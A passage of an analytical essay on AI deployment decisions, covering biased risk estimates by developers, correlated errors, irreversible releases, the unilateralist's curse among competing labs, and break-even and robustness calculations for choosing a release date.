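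A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's assumptions. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes it made would quickly decay. They also argued that if dangerous black holes did not decay, natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 15 percent chance of failing, both fail only about 2 percent of the time.

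### Estimates from interested parties

The company that estimates the risks usually also profits from deployment, and small biases in several inputs can combine into a large one. Suppose a developer in year 4 of the worked example estimates the hazard at twice its real value, and the rate of safety gain and the deployment risk at half their real values. The threshold rises from 6 to 21 percent, and a real deployment risk of up to 42 percent looks acceptable because the developer estimates it at half that. An outsider might still find each of the three estimates reasonable.

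Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that AI companies have a strong reason not to produce an honest estimate of total risk, because it would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist at all. None of the five company policies they reviewed, all from early 2025 or before, provided for putting probabilities on the risks. They expect an honest total to be high, because they think that anyone who built a superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster. Companies still have not published total risk estimates, which is consistent with the paper's explanation but also with Karnofsky's view that well-grounded numbers may not yet be possible.

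They also criticize the policies for ignoring the chance that tests miss a danger. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, and the test fails to detect it one time in five. After a clean result, there is still about a 2 percent chance that the model has the capability, but a developer that treats the result as proof of safety would count that chance as zero in the comparison.

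Other critics object to developers deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over both roles and use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker limits, especially for military AI.

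They add that hurried adoption could make the United States less secure by building unreliable systems into its defenses, which adversaries could exploit. If so, hurrying would create part of the danger used to justify it. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem among companies. If each company includes the systems it expects from rivals in its baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

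A financial interest does not show that an estimate is wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that people who protest against a technology may build models that exaggerate its dangers, just as its supporters may build models that understate them. These possible biases are good reasons to have other people check the numbers, but they are not evidence for deploying or for waiting.

### When the same error affects both risks

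Faster AI progress can make both rivals and the developer's own model more dangerous. In the next example, a developer does not know whether progress will be slow or fast, but deployment risk falls at a rate of 0.3 a year either way.

| AI progress | Yearly hazard | Deployment risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Fast | 4% | 12% | 11.8% |

The developer is close to the crossover in both cases. But if it combined the fast-progress hazard with the slow-progress deployment risk, it would compare a 3 percent risk with an 11.8 percent threshold and conclude that deployment was clearly justified. A developer could easily make this mistake after a sudden advance in AI if it raised its estimate of the danger from rivals but kept last year's estimate of the danger from its own models.

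Both risks rise together here, so an error about the speed of progress partly cancels out when they are compared. This makes the decision less uncertain than the separate ranges suggest. How much of the error cancels depends on how quickly safety research improves. In the fast case, if AI also doubles the rate of safety gain, the threshold falls to 6.3 percent, and a developer with a 12 percent deployment risk should wait. If researchers struggle to keep up and the rate halves, the threshold rises to 21 percent, and the same developer should deploy.

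Tests can also create shared errors. If a simulated network is easier to attack than real ones, a developer may overestimate what criminals could do with its model and with a rival's, and how much its own model would help defenders. The best response is to estimate all the inputs together for each scenario, as in the table, instead of choosing a separate range for each input.

### Choices that cannot be undone

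The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out a disadvantage of irreversible decisions. In their example, once someone has built on a natural area, nobody can act on later evidence that it should have been preserved.

The same applies to an AI release. Suppose a release is equally likely to prevent ten serious attacks a year or to cause six more, and a year of study would reveal which. Over five years, releasing immediately prevents 10 attacks on average. Waiting a year and then releasing only if the study shows that the release would prevent attacks prevents 20 on average.

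If the developer can withdraw the model, and a year of use is as informative as a year of study, releasing immediately prevents 22 attacks on average. The argument for waiting to learn more is therefore much stronger when the developer plans to publish the model's weights than when it can switch the model off. Even if it withdraws the model, the developer cannot undo earlier attacks or make attackers forget what they have learned.

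Waiting can also be irreversible, so keeping options open is valuable only if those options will still exist later. Suppose attackers and defenders will both have an equivalent model in a year, after which a release would make no difference. If releasing now would prevent two attacks on average, waiting a year gives up the chance to prevent them.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Under Dutch nuclear rules, for example, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 100 people is one-hundredth of the probability for one that kills ten, although the death toll is only ten times as high. But if waiting could also lead to an irreversible catastrophe, the developer has to apply the same margin to both risks.

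### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is honest and careful, the number of developers can make premature deployment likely. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that the crossover has passed. The chance that at least one of them deploys too early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With N developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is

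1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the world and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic one determines what happens. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

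Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

Too much caution does little damage in this model, because somebody else will probably carry out a good project. It can do more damage when only one developer has the capability, as may briefly have been true of Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, because no rival can make up for it. However, there is also no rival who could release an equivalent system too early. The model also assumes that who acts doesn't matter, but a careful company's release may be much safer than a careless one's.

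The 41 percent figure depends on the developers making independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same misleading test, the chance that any of them deployed too early could be as low as 10 percent, but all five might then do so at once.

The curse can also prevent restraint when restraint requires everyone's agreement. If a common limit on AI development needs all five companies to agree, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the limit fails 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution.

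They suggest that developers can counter the curse by sharing their evidence and reasoning before deciding. Each developer can also lower its own estimate by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favor of going ahead. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the project's estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect everyone who acts independently, because rational people can allow for it.

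The third option is to defer to the group. A majority vote among the five developers would reduce the chance of wrongly deploying from 41 percent to under 1 percent, as long as their errors were independent. Scientists have cooperated in this way before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend some genetic engineering research until they could discuss its safety, and adopted guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

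A vote among AI companies would be harder to trust. If they all profit from deployment, their biases will not cancel out. Sharing the evidence could spread dangerous knowledge, and a company could vote while planning to ignore the result. The vote would also exclude both members of the public who bear the risk and companies that chose not to build the capability because they thought it was too dangerous.

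Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed the group. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, presumably thought he should not leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped restore the balance. AI companies already have commercial reasons to deploy early, so the curse is more likely to add to a bias towards deployment than to correct a bias against it.

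### Using weak estimates

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without settling them. A developer would consider its estimate alongside capability tests, expert judgment and established principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. If the estimate exceeded a limit, the developer might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The developer would not automatically have to cancel the release.

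This protects the decision from a single bad estimate, but it also lets a company ignore an inconvenient one. The company could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how it may respond to each result. For example, it could add safeguards in response to a high estimate but not remove any in response to a low one. Such a rule would favor caution, which might be a mistake if delay were the greater danger.

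A developer can also calculate how high the hazard would have to be to justify deploying today, instead of estimating the hazard itself. Binder's condition gives this break-even hazard as s × r / (f × (1 − r)). The table is based on the assumption that deployment risk falls at a rate of 0.3 a year.

| Deployment risk | Deployment removes all of the hazard | Removes half | Removes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
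| 1% | 0.3% a year | 0.6% a year | 1.5% a year |
| 6% | 1.9% a year | 3.8% a year | 9.6% a year |
| 20% | 7.5% a year | 15% a year | 37.5% a year |

Experts may find it easier to judge whether a hazard is above 10 percent a year than to give an exact figure. If nearly all of them think it is lower, a developer should wait if deployment carries a 6 percent risk and would remove only a fifth of the hazard. Break-even analysis does not help much when plausible estimates of the hazard fall on both sides of the break-even point, and it still requires estimates of the other inputs.

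Setting the conditions for release in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues note that a fixed limit on risk also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low risk estimate. The conditions may also rest on early guesses that turn out to be wrong, so companies need to revise them. Karnofsky suggests that critics watch how often companies make revisions and whether they resolve the open questions they list. A company could also apply changes only to later models, so that it can't loosen the conditions just to release the current one.

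The company must also be able to afford to keep its promise. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic originally committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause if necessary, but later removed this commitment from its policy.

Outside assessors can reduce the influence of a company's interests. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different steps of the same threat, so that none of them controls the final number. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, while others consider acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. But if these five estimates are multiplied together and each is 50 percent too high, the result will be more than seven times the correct figure. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with the two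 teams criticizing each other's work over repeated rounds.

Outsiders also need information that no single organization has. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about potential attackers and about weaknesses in society's defenses.

Finally, a developer can look for a deployment date that works reasonably well under many assumptions, even if it is not the best under any. The next table shows the chance of surviving ten years in the worked example if the hazard estimate is right, ten times too high or ten times too low, assuming that deployment removes the whole hazard.

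| Real hazard | Deploy at month 7 | Deploy at year 2 | Deploy at year 4 | Deploy at year 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 83.2% | 88.9% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| As estimated | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Ten times the estimate | 80.6% | 77.1% | 61.0% | 16.2% |

Year 4 is the best date if the estimate is right, but it is almost 20 points worse than month 7 if the real hazard is ten times as high. Year 2 is never the best of the four dates, but it is never more than about 7 points below the best. A developer very unsure of the hazard could reasonably choose year 2.

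That choice depends on deployment removing the hazard. If deployment removes none of it, deploying at year 2 is worse than never deploying. A date that allows for errors in one input may therefore be a poor choice if another input is wrong, and testing many models does not help with a danger that all of them leave out.

### Refusing to compare

A developer that considers such uncertain numbers worse than none must still either release the model or wait. If its deployment risk is 6 percent and falls at a rate of 0.3 a year, releasing today reduces total risk only if deployment would remove a hazard of more than about 1.9 percent a year, and waiting reduces it only if that hazard is lower. Either way, the developer acts as if it had estimated the hazard. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model.

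This reply does not apply to someone who believes that a company may never impose such a risk without consent, because they can oppose the release without estimating the hazard. A company that says it deploys because the world would otherwise be more dangerous cannot use this defense, since it is already making a claim about the hazard.

Collman and colleagues argue that companies should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. Executives may quote the middle of a wide range and forget the rest. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in an estimate that is never written down, and leaving it unwritten does not make it more accurate. If a company publishes a hazard of 0.2 to 20 percent a year along with its reasons, others can at least work out which parts of that range would make it wrong to deploy.
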